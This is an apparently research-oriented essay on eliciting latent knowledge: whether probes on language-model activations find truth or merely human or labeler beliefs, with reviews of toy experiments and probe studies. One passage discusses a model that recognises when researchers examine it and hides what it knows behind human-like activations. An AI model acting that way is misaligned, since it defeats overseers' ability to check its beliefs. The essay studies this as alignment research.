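Burns accepts that a superhuman model trained on human text will also represent what people would say, and that a search without labels might find that feature instead of the truth. The proposed solution depends on the model having few truth-like features. Burns suggests that on a typical question, it helps a model to consider whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. A researcher could then find every truth-like feature by repeatedly searching for one uncorrelated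 with those already found. Choosing among them would take perhaps one to three bits of information. Burns thinks even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would be manageable.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many features would pass the logical tests that truth passes. They argue that features for superstitions, and for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, help a model predict text on the internet, and that networks can represent a great many features. Their theorems and experiments concern one search method, CCS, and when they presented the work they acknowledged that they had no solid evidence about how many truth-like features there are.

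The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Burns counts the features that a model computes consistently, whatever it reads, while Farquhar and colleagues count the features that would be useful to a model. A model may be able to work out what Bill Gates would say but do so only when he comes up. Few truth-like features would then be active in any one prompt, and the wording would determine which ones. A researcher who searched with a single prompt could find a short list of features that did not include truth.

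Farquhar's group raised a harder case when discussing their results. A very capable system might model minds that are not human, including a near copy of itself that is mistaken about the point in question. It might do this because working out what would follow if one were wrong is a basic part of reasoning. No test of general knowledge or intelligence would distinguish the copy's beliefs from the system's own.

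A commenter on Burns's post argued that, for purely geometric reasons, a model could have an astronomically large number of directions that are consistent under negation. Suppose a model stores each of 300 unrelated facts along its own dimension, and negating a fact reverses its sign. Each way of marking the 300 facts true or false then corresponds to one such direction, which gives 2³⁰⁰ directions. Another commenter objected that a network's parameters limit how many useful features it can compute. Both can be right, because nearly all of those directions are arbitrary combinations that the network never uses. These directions could still mislead a search that tests only for consistency.

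If someone can check some answers, the number of features matters less than this dispute suggests. Suppose each false candidate is wrong on a random 10% of questions, and a researcher discards any candidate that gets a verified answer wrong. The table shows how many verified answers the researcher needs to bring the expected number of remaining false candidates below 0.01.

| Truth-like features, including truth | Verified answers needed |
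|---|---|
| 8 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 175 |
| 2³⁰⁰ | 2,018 |

Going from eight candidates to a million less than triples the number of verified answers needed. The assumption that candidates differ from the truth on random questions matters far more. A feature for the worldview of the best authors differs from the truth only where those authors are wrong. Nobody has verified answers to those questions, so no number of verified answers will rule that feature out.

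### Telling the features apart without labels

Burns therefore looks for a way to tell the two features apart without verified answers. A superhuman model knows more than people do, so on a question about which people have no opinion, a feature for human belief should give a score near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give a score closer to 0% or 100%. A researcher could run both features on many such questions and keep the one whose scores are farther from 50%.

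A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information. The sailor, for example, has no doubts about the shape of the Earth. Burns answered that the researcher can choose questions on which people clearly have no view. The commenter agreed that this might work.

The reply holds if each feature is the same direction on every question. The researcher could then find the feature for the model's own belief using obscure questions and apply it to lightning, where people are confident. But if the model uses one feature for obscure technical matters and another for everyday claims, the choice made on the first won't carry over to the second. The test also rules out only features that represent ignorant people, so it would miss an imagined expert with confident but mistaken views, or the near copy that is wrong about one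 point.

Burns discusses one such rival, a feature for what a deceptive AI system would say. Burns suggests that a model simulating a liar has to track when the liar is lying, so its activations should be better at predicting where the two features disagree than they are when it simulates an honest speaker. Burns calls this a rough sketch. Even if it works for liars, it doesn't help with the mistaken copy, which tells no lies for the model to track.

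The same commenter then suggested that a model might hide what it knows. It might perform well in training, recognize when researchers are examining it, and produce only activations that match human beliefs while they do. None of the proposed tests would reveal the truth in that case, since they all depend on the activations containing it. The commenter described this as close to a worst case but thought it called for checks during training. Burns had assumed from the outset that the model does not try to obscure its representations, so the objection narrows where the proposal applies but does not refute it.

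Another reader suggested testing whether a feature that accepts "P" and "if P then Q" also accepts "Q". The reader argued that a model should be more consistent about its own beliefs than about other people's, because working through every implication of an imagined worldview takes a lot of computation for little benefit. This seems plausible for a hastily imagined character but less so for a belief system that the pretraining text covers at length.

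Another reader proposed using all the candidate features instead of choosing one. A cautious developer could reject a plan if any salient and consistent feature that gets the obvious cases right rates the plan as bad. As long as truth is among those features, this rule would block every plan that the model correctly represents as bad. It would also reject good plans that people wrongly object to. A developer who applied the same rule to statements, accepting only those that every feature marks as true, would avoid repeating the lightning myth but would get no answer on any question where people are wrong and the model is right.

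### A labeler who isn't in the corpus

These arguments explain why a base model would represent beliefs that many writers share. The pretraining text contains almost no evidence of this labeler's own opinions, so the arguments apply to the labeler only if the model can work out what the labeler is like from what it already knows about people.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe how it might do so. They treat a base model as a mixture of possible speakers:

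p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's hidden state, including beliefs, goals and mood. A model infers from c which speakers are likely, then predicts what each would say. The labeler's hidden state is one value of z. That value needn't have occurred in training if the context narrows the possibilities enough.

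Kang and colleagues report that short samples of a person's dialogue are enough to get a base model to imitate that person. They compared models' continuations of three collections of conversations with what people had written, using a score where 1 means that the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, well above the scores of versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that base models reproduce the range of things people say. It is much weaker evidence that they reproduce a particular labeler's mistakes, because a model could match the overall distribution of text while mispredicting each individual's false beliefs.

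In their discussion of open problems, Kang and colleagues observe that models struggle to "unknow" what a less educated speaker would not know. They add that base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. They report no measurements of either pattern. If they are right, knowledge is closer to the default and ignorance takes extra work to simulate, which would give truth some advantage over the judgment of a poorly informed labeler.

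A model's ability to infer one person's opinions also depends on the subject. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested several open models on data from an online debate site, giving them a person's demographic details, stated positions on other issues, or both. Each kind of information improved the predictions. Demographics mattered more for politics and religion, and earlier positions mattered more for sports and entertainment, where tastes are more individual. Fine-tuning labels are a long list of earlier positions, so they supply the kind of information that helped with individual tastes. But mistakes about rivers are factual errors rather than tastes, and the debate data don't show whether one factual error predicts another.

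Models also appear able to represent a hidden source they have never encountered. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of which state the process is in. Linear probes recovered that estimate from the models' activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Interventions on the activations indicated that the models used this estimate to make predictions. A person's opinions are far more complicated than these processes, so the result shows only that pretrained models have the general ability to infer an unseen source from its output.

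This ability favors the labeler over truth to the extent that it shortens the labeler's description. If pretraining has supplied 1,000 kinds of people and the labeler is exactly one of them, picking out the right kind takes about 10 bits. In the earlier bits-per-label example, a head start of that size for truth lasted only 21 labels. Real labelers won't match a ready-made type exactly. Kang and colleagues stress that a few demographic traits leave most of an individual unspecified, and each remaining quirk adds to the description. Here too, errors that many people share threaten truth more than the labeler's isolated mistakes do.

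In Marks and colleagues' account, training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They cite a model that developers trained to use outdated bird names, which then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the Danube label might become more like someone who knows little geography. It could then misplace the Rhine too, even if the labeler knows where the Rhine flows. Such an error would be evidence that the model had learned a type of person instead of this labeler, and researchers could look for it by testing the model on geography questions that the labeler gets right.

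## Controlled training experiments on how a truth feature forms

In an artificial corpus, the researcher decides which statements are true, who gets them wrong and how. Training small networks on such corpora directly tests Burns's argument that tracking truth helps a model predict text because authors who have been careful so far will continue to be. These networks can form a truth feature, but in the experiments so far it first encodes information about the speaker, and it often represents little more than what speakers usually agree on.

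### Truthful and untruthful personas

The idea goes back to Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No single source is right about everything, so they asked how a model could connect true statements that different sources make about different subjects. They proposed that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that the model groups these sources into a truthful persona. They count text as truthful if it agrees with facts most domain experts accept, so the persona is hard to distinguish from the worldview of the most accurate authors.

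The first experiment tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations at the end of a question predicted whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes) of about 65%. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the probe must have relied on something about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption. This suggests that the model anticipates what kind of speaker will answer, but it is not evidence of a feature that marks statements as true.

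Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help answer a question about climate. The share of truthful answers still rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Equal amounts of training on two ordinary question sets brought no improvement. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions left out of training, and a quarter of the training examples worked about as well as all of them.

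Part of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

One experiment used a small transformer trained only on equations written by simulated speakers, so that the researchers could control what the model had read. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, the true meaning might be addition, so that applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5, and the false meaning subtraction, which gives 1. In one corpus, some speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, speakers differed in which operators they used reliably, so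 there was no generally truthful group.

Probes predicted truthfulness on new operators better when the corpus contained a truthful group. With such a group, the network predicted the true meaning for a fourth operator after a speaker had used the true meanings of three others. Without the group, it predicted the false meaning, because the most similar speaker in training had been wrong about that operator.

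In the corpus with a truthful group, the network's activations contained both the true and the false answer before it wrote either. Probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96%, whoever was speaking. Fine-tuning for honesty might therefore only need to change which answer the network selects.

However, Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. As with Andreas's encyclopedia, the network could therefore learn which of two groups each speaker belonged to, but not which group was right.

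### One hidden variable, two statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the speaker's name and every cue of style. Each training sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". A hidden variable decides whether the sequence is true, with both attributes correct, or corrupted, with both random.

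Suppose there are 100 countries and 100 capitals, and 80% of sequences are true. The model must predict the word that follows "France Paris Japan" or "France Lima Japan". If its prediction doesn't use the first pair, it should give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100, or 80.2%, in both cases.

The first pair is strong evidence about the hidden variable. "Paris" follows "France" in all true sequences and in 1 in 100 corrupted sequences, so after "France Paris" the probability that the sequence is true is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.002), or 99.75%. "France Lima" can only come from a corrupted sequence, where every capital is equally likely.

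| Information the model uses | Probability of "Tokyo", true sequence | Probability of "Tokyo", corrupted sequence | Average loss on the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the memorized capitals | 80.2% | 80.2% | 2.03 bits |
| Also whether the first pair is correct | 99.75% | 1% | 1.35 bits |
| Also the hidden variable itself | 100% | 1% | 1.33 bits |

Checking the first pair therefore saves nearly all of the possible 0.70 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the possible saving approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) as the number of attributes grows, where ρ is the share of true sequences. This limit is largest, at one bit, when half the sequences are true. It is only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, as in their main experiments.

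The argument holds only if false statements also cluster in real text. The cited evidence is a corpus of news articles in which annotators labeled 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would count as "false". The figure is therefore weak evidence that untrue statements cluster.

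### Facts first, truth later

The main network had one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalization, and no feedforward layer. It had to learn 512 subjects and their attributes, and it memorized nearly all of them within about 1,000 batches of training. At that point it predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty even in corrupted sequences, where that prediction was almost always wrong.

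The truth feature appeared much later and quite abruptly, after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. A linear classifier could then separate true from corrupted sequences, and at about the same time the network became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false first pair. The feature took longer to appear as errors became rarer. It still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

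Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simpler model, where every word has its own coordinate and attention is spread evenly over the words so far. After training, "France" makes the layer add Paris and subtract France, while "Paris" makes it add France and subtract Paris. These terms cancel in "France Paris" but not in "France Lima", because "Lima" adds Peru and subtracts Lima. Four terms then remain, which makes the activation vector longer.

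Normalization then divides each vector by its length. If every coefficient is 1, the vector at the capital's position has length √2, or 1.41, after a true pair and √3, or 1.73, after a false one. One coordinate, which only marks sequence position, equals 1 in both cases. After normalization it is 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one, so a simple threshold on this coordinate separates true pairs from false ones. They prove that no linear boundary could separate them before normalization.

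The same step adjusts the network's confidence. When the vector is shorter, the scores are larger after the division, which sharpens the prediction of "Tokyo". After "France Lima", the leftover Paris term gives Paris the same score as Tokyo, and the prediction is flatter.

So the network detects falsehood by comparing a statement with what it has memorized. It would react the same way to a correct statement that contradicted its memory. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their model means the attribute that appears most often with a subject.

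### Checks on larger models

The order of learning was the same when they trained ordinary small transformers, with two to nine layers, on pairs of English sentences that were both true or both false. They also tested predictions of the theory on pretrained models. In Llama-3-8B, the correct final word of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. This supports the claim that the model uses the reliability of earlier text.

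The evidence on timing is weaker. It comes from tests of saved Pythia-6.9B checkpoints on statements that followed either true or false context. Memorization is the share of final words the model predicted correctly. The probe's score measures how well it distinguished true context from false, and 0.5 is chance.

| Training step | Memorization | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
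|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In Pythia the two processes overlap, perhaps because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. Normalization also did not produce the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The toy model's mechanism can form a truth feature, but Pythia probably uses a different one.

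A model may also rely on truth at some points in training and not at others. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, prompted OLMo3 checkpoints with obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training continued, the models switched repeatedly between answering according to what is true and what sounds true. In another test, where the answers in the prompt happened to count upward, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to zero and recovered within about 40 billion tokens of training. These tests measure answers, so a truth feature could persist in the activations even when the model stops relying on it.

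### Reliability as agreement

In both toy worlds, the model benefits from tracking truth only because some speakers are more reliable than others. In the two-pair corpus, the truth of the first statement and the reliability of its source are almost the same thing, so a probe trained on it can't show whether the network represents "this statement is true" or "this source is reliable". Sequences that mixed true and false statements from one source would help separate the two.

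Models can also learn to treat a meaningless label as a sign of reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of those aliases. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and another marked those that did not. When they later trained the model on new definitions, it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The effect was small and not entirely consistent. On a more direct test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag.

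The reliable tag was reliable only in that it agreed with other training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this directly by fine-tuning models on contradictory biographies of invented people. Llama-2-7B preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style version 64% of the time. They then invented newspapers and varied how often other biographies supported each one. The model showed almost no preference when support was equal, but when it was unequal, the model came to favor the newspaper that agreed with the majority, including on people about whom there was no other evidence.

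Agreement is a good guide to truth when people make independent mistakes. When they share a mistake, it favors the mistake.

### When most speakers share an error

Suppose most speakers in the two-pair world say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The network memorizes Sydney, so the terms cancel after "Australia Sydney" but not after "Australia Canberra". If the mechanism above holds, the network would treat the common error as true and the correct answer as a sign of corruption.

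A more capable network could learn that there are two kinds of speaker, but doing so may barely improve its predictions. If a third of speakers are always right and the rest share one set of false beliefs about a tenth of all facts, knowing the speaker's type saves 0.92 bits on a disputed fact and nothing on other facts. In a document with two statements, the first reveals the type a tenth of the time and the second is disputed a tenth of the time, so the average saving on the second is about 0.009 bits. By the twentieth statement of a longer document, an earlier one has usually revealed the type, and the average saving is about 0.08 bits. Long documents by one author should therefore help a model distinguish careful authors from ordinary ones, but not learn which group is right.

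Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone who wrote its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about a fictional world written by simulated experts. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because experts who knew a fact gave the same answer while the errors were spread across different wrong answers.

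That method fails if everyone makes the same error. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still succeed if people write more about what they know, and in their experiments accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own subjects. For example, if 10% of people know a fact and the other 90% share one false belief about it, the correct answer becomes more common only if each person who knows the fact writes about it more than nine times as often as each of the others.

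Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, varied the structure of the errors more directly, training networks from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with correct and incorrect solutions. The usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, is misleading because a model can pass it by copying the training frequencies. If there are ten possible wrong answers, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Krestnikov instead measured the correct answer's share of the total probability given to it and all the possible wrong answers, so a model that copies the frequencies scores 50%.

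With random errors, the correct answer's share was 59% in a network of 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the share stayed close to 50% at every size. The same contrast appeared in networks of up to 3 billion parameters, where the share was 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with a single false rule. When a digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared, so that the network could learn to predict the error, the share fell to 43–45%. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer the digit selected.

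Frequency mattered more. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the network ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of comparisons, and when the rule supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%. With one other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct answer ranked higher slightly more often. Krestnikov has no explanation for this backed by measurements.

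As in the earlier bits-per-label example, predictable errors interfered with learning the truth more than random ones did. These results also cast doubt on the example's use of description length. Krestnikov increased the number of constants that a false rule had to store from 1 to 64, which should have favored the truth, but the correct answer's share did not rise. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that it would.

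An experiment on a large model comes closer to a world in which every source shares an error. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported the same false claim, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model often used the claim in related tasks and defended it in argument, and in tests with linear probes the claim often resembled genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were easier to dislodge and looked less like genuine knowledge internally. Consistent documents can therefore shift a truth-like feature, but less so when the claim conflicts with much else that the model has learned. This resistance is encouraging for truth, but it may not help with misconceptions like the one about lightning, which contradict little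 else that most people write.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines speakers of differing reliability, errors that most of the speakers share, and a probe for truth. Ravfogel and colleagues probe for truth but use only random errors. Krestnikov uses systematic errors but includes neither speakers nor a probe.

The missing experiment would extend the two-pair corpus to documents of about 20 statements, each document written by one speaker. Careful speakers would be right about nearly everything, and ordinary speakers would share one set of misconceptions. Some documents would also contain measurements that depend on the true facts regardless of the speaker, because otherwise "true" would again be only the experimenter's label for one group's beliefs.

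A researcher would train the probe on facts that both groups get right, with random errors as the false examples, and then test it on the misconceptions. If the probe marked "Australia Sydney" as true, it would be tracking popular belief, but if it marked "Australia Canberra" as true, it could be tracking either the truth or what the careful speakers say. To tell these two apart, the researcher would need to give the careful speakers a few shared errors of their own that the measurements contradict. The researcher could then vary the share of ordinary speakers, the length of the documents and the number of measurements to see when the probe's answers change.

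The researcher could use the same corpus to test what the network learns from a fallible labeler's verdicts. The labeler would be a new speaker who holds the common misconceptions and a few false beliefs that nobody else shares. The researcher would fine-tune the network on this speaker's verdicts, leaving some examples of both kinds out of training. The network's answers on those examples would show whether it had learned the truth, popular belief or this labeler's judgment, and repeating the test with more labels would show when it switches from one to another.

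## Supervised probes for truth and for other people's beliefs

Researchers who want to find a truth feature in a model trained on real text have to label some statements themselves and train a probe on them. Such probes can detect whether a simple statement is true, and similar ones can detect what a character in a story believes. Probes can usually detect facts in earlier layers and with fewer errors than they can detect anyone's beliefs about those facts. But people supply the labels, so a probe that predicts them perfectly may be detecting what informed people believe instead of what is true.

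### How a probe works

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a model and records the activations at one layer. Most researchers use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear form:

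p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w contains one weight for each number in h. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. A weighted sum of 2, for example, gives a probability of 88%. Researchers call w the truth direction at that layer.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, one that ranks statements at random scores about 0.5, and one that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

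A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labeling of a few hundred statements, so researchers test it on statements they left out of training. They also check that the probe isn't creating the distinction itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Probes for the truth of statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the pretrained model.

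Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the color words identified perfectly whether a color came from the belief or from reality.

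They then looked for the part of the activations that determines which color the model answers with. They copied a small slice of the activations from one passage into another and checked whether the answer changed to the first passage's color. The slice that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, about nine-tenths as strongly. It therefore held a color without marking it as belief or fact, even though the probe could read that distinction from nearby activations.

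### Do truth directions generalize?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small nonlinear classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a linear probe was enough, and that its direction carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements.

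Poulis and colleagues found a version of this failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated statements, the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, getting nearly all of them backwards. A feature for whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result, because it would be equally active for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, the comparison with memorized pairs produces a similar feature.

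Bürger and colleagues (2024) had explained the problem with two directions, a general one that tracks truth in both plain and negated statements and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues showed that their relative strength depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. The general direction dominated in later layers, where the probe trained on plain statements also worked well on negations.

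Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models being less capable. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also probed only one layer of each model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are still mixed. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come from the choice of layer.

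Transfer to question answering was better than these results suggest. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 64% of those a probe accepted. Their figures imply that only about 20% of the answers it rejected were correct. However, the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

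One explanation is that the model believed many of those wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that when probes trained on ordinary true and false statements are applied to a model's own answers, their scores follow what the model believes more than what is correct. The scores also predict whether the model will retract an answer. We would want a truth-tracking feature to behave this way.

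The labels create a related problem when the probe is trained. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may never have encountered the city of Bissau. If so, labeling a statement about Bissau as true trains the probe to find a fact the model hasn't learned, and the probe may learn an accidental feature of the sentence instead.

Other studies found that probes often fail to transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several datasets on three models and found widespread failures. It describes most pairs of probe directions as nearly orthogonal, but its threshold is a cosine similarity below 0.5, which allows any angle above 60 degrees. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so many of these pairs could still be much more similar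 than chance.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) suggests that probes trained on one or a few datasets may learn quirks of those datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets gave much better transfer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialized truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. After removing the directions shared by all the datasets, they could still train accurate probes for a single kind of statement, but those probes were near chance on the rest.

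Their analysis also explains why the angle between two probes can be a poor guide to how well they transfer. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. A probe's components along those thousands of directions barely affect its classifications, but they do affect the angle. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by how much the activations vary along each direction explained 98%.

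The evidence that models use a general truth direction is mixed. Ying and colleagues found that shifting Llama-8B's activations along most specialized directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report that steering along probe directions reliably changes what models do, with the most encouraging results in individual attention heads (the components that move information between words). General directions may still be useful for monitoring a model where they are poor for controlling it.

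### What a character believes

Probes for other people's beliefs use almost the same method with different labels. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took stories from a set of questions about people's beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each version ends with a statement about the pitcher, and the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement is true and another to predict whether Noor believes it.

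| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families and added checks, such as showing that probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. The table below also includes the experiments on Anna's cup, but their accuracy figures are for the models' answers, not for probes.

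| Study | The facts | The character's belief | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Accurate in many heads, best in the middle layers | Above 80% in one group of middle-layer heads, near chance in most others | Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66% in Mistral-7B |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | 95–100%, generally from the first layers | About 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, from the middle layers | Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions of a story correctly 91% of the time, up from 47% |
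| Steele and colleagues | 97–100% of answers correct | 90–98% of answers correct | Removing the component for either kind of question nearly eliminated correct answers to it |

The facts seem to have a clear advantage in the first two studies, but part of it comes from the stories' design. The swap happens in every version, so whether a statement is true depends only on which milk it mentions. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting whether the statement matches the latest event. Truth could be read with 95% accuracy even from Pythia-70M, a tiny model.

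Whether Noor believes the statement depends on which milk it mentions and whether she saw the swap. No weighted sum of those two facts separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows, so a linear probe works only if the model has already combined them. The comparison shows that a false belief takes an extra step to compute, but not that models represent truth in general more readily than belief in general. "True" here means only what the story states.

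The belief features were also more fragile. When Bortoletto and colleagues added ten random tokens before the final statement, or a second statement taken from another story, accuracy fell for the character's belief but stayed around 95% or higher for the facts. Instruction tuning improved the accuracy of the belief probes by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter model. A small base model may therefore represent other people's beliefs much less well than a fine-tuned one does, but this gap may close as models get larger.

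The interventions show that models use something close to what the probes detect. Zhu and colleagues found that shifting activations toward "Noor believes this" changed little, possibly because the model's representation of the facts was much stronger. Shifting them toward "Noor believes this and it is false" produced the large effect in the table. In another model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The model answered both versions correctly for 38% of stories, up from 37%, so the intervention seems mostly to have pushed its answers away from the facts.

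Steele and colleagues located the switch between truth and belief more precisely. They copied a slice of activations from the end of one question into another. The first question asked about somebody else's belief and involved a different object and color. The second asked about Anna's cup, and the model would otherwise have answered it with the true color. The answer changed every time to the color Anna believed the cup was, rather than the color from the other passage. The slice therefore selects whose view the model reports without containing the answer. A separate slice makes the model report reality, also without containing the answer.

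When the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality and began "The cup is", the models gave the true color 75–100% of the time. This is direct evidence that they default to the facts. But the passage states which color is real, whereas a labeler's training examples contain no such marker.

Models seem to infer a character's belief when a question calls for it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that looks back at what the character could see and retrieves the relevant information. This fits the suggestion that a model might infer what Bill Gates would say only when he comes up.

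The mechanism for tracking other people's beliefs may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compared false beliefs with other records that can become outdated, such as a photograph or a copied value in a program. It found a general computation for tracking how a record differs from reality, and no separate mechanism for belief. We would expect this if a model stores beliefs as small departures from a single version of reality.

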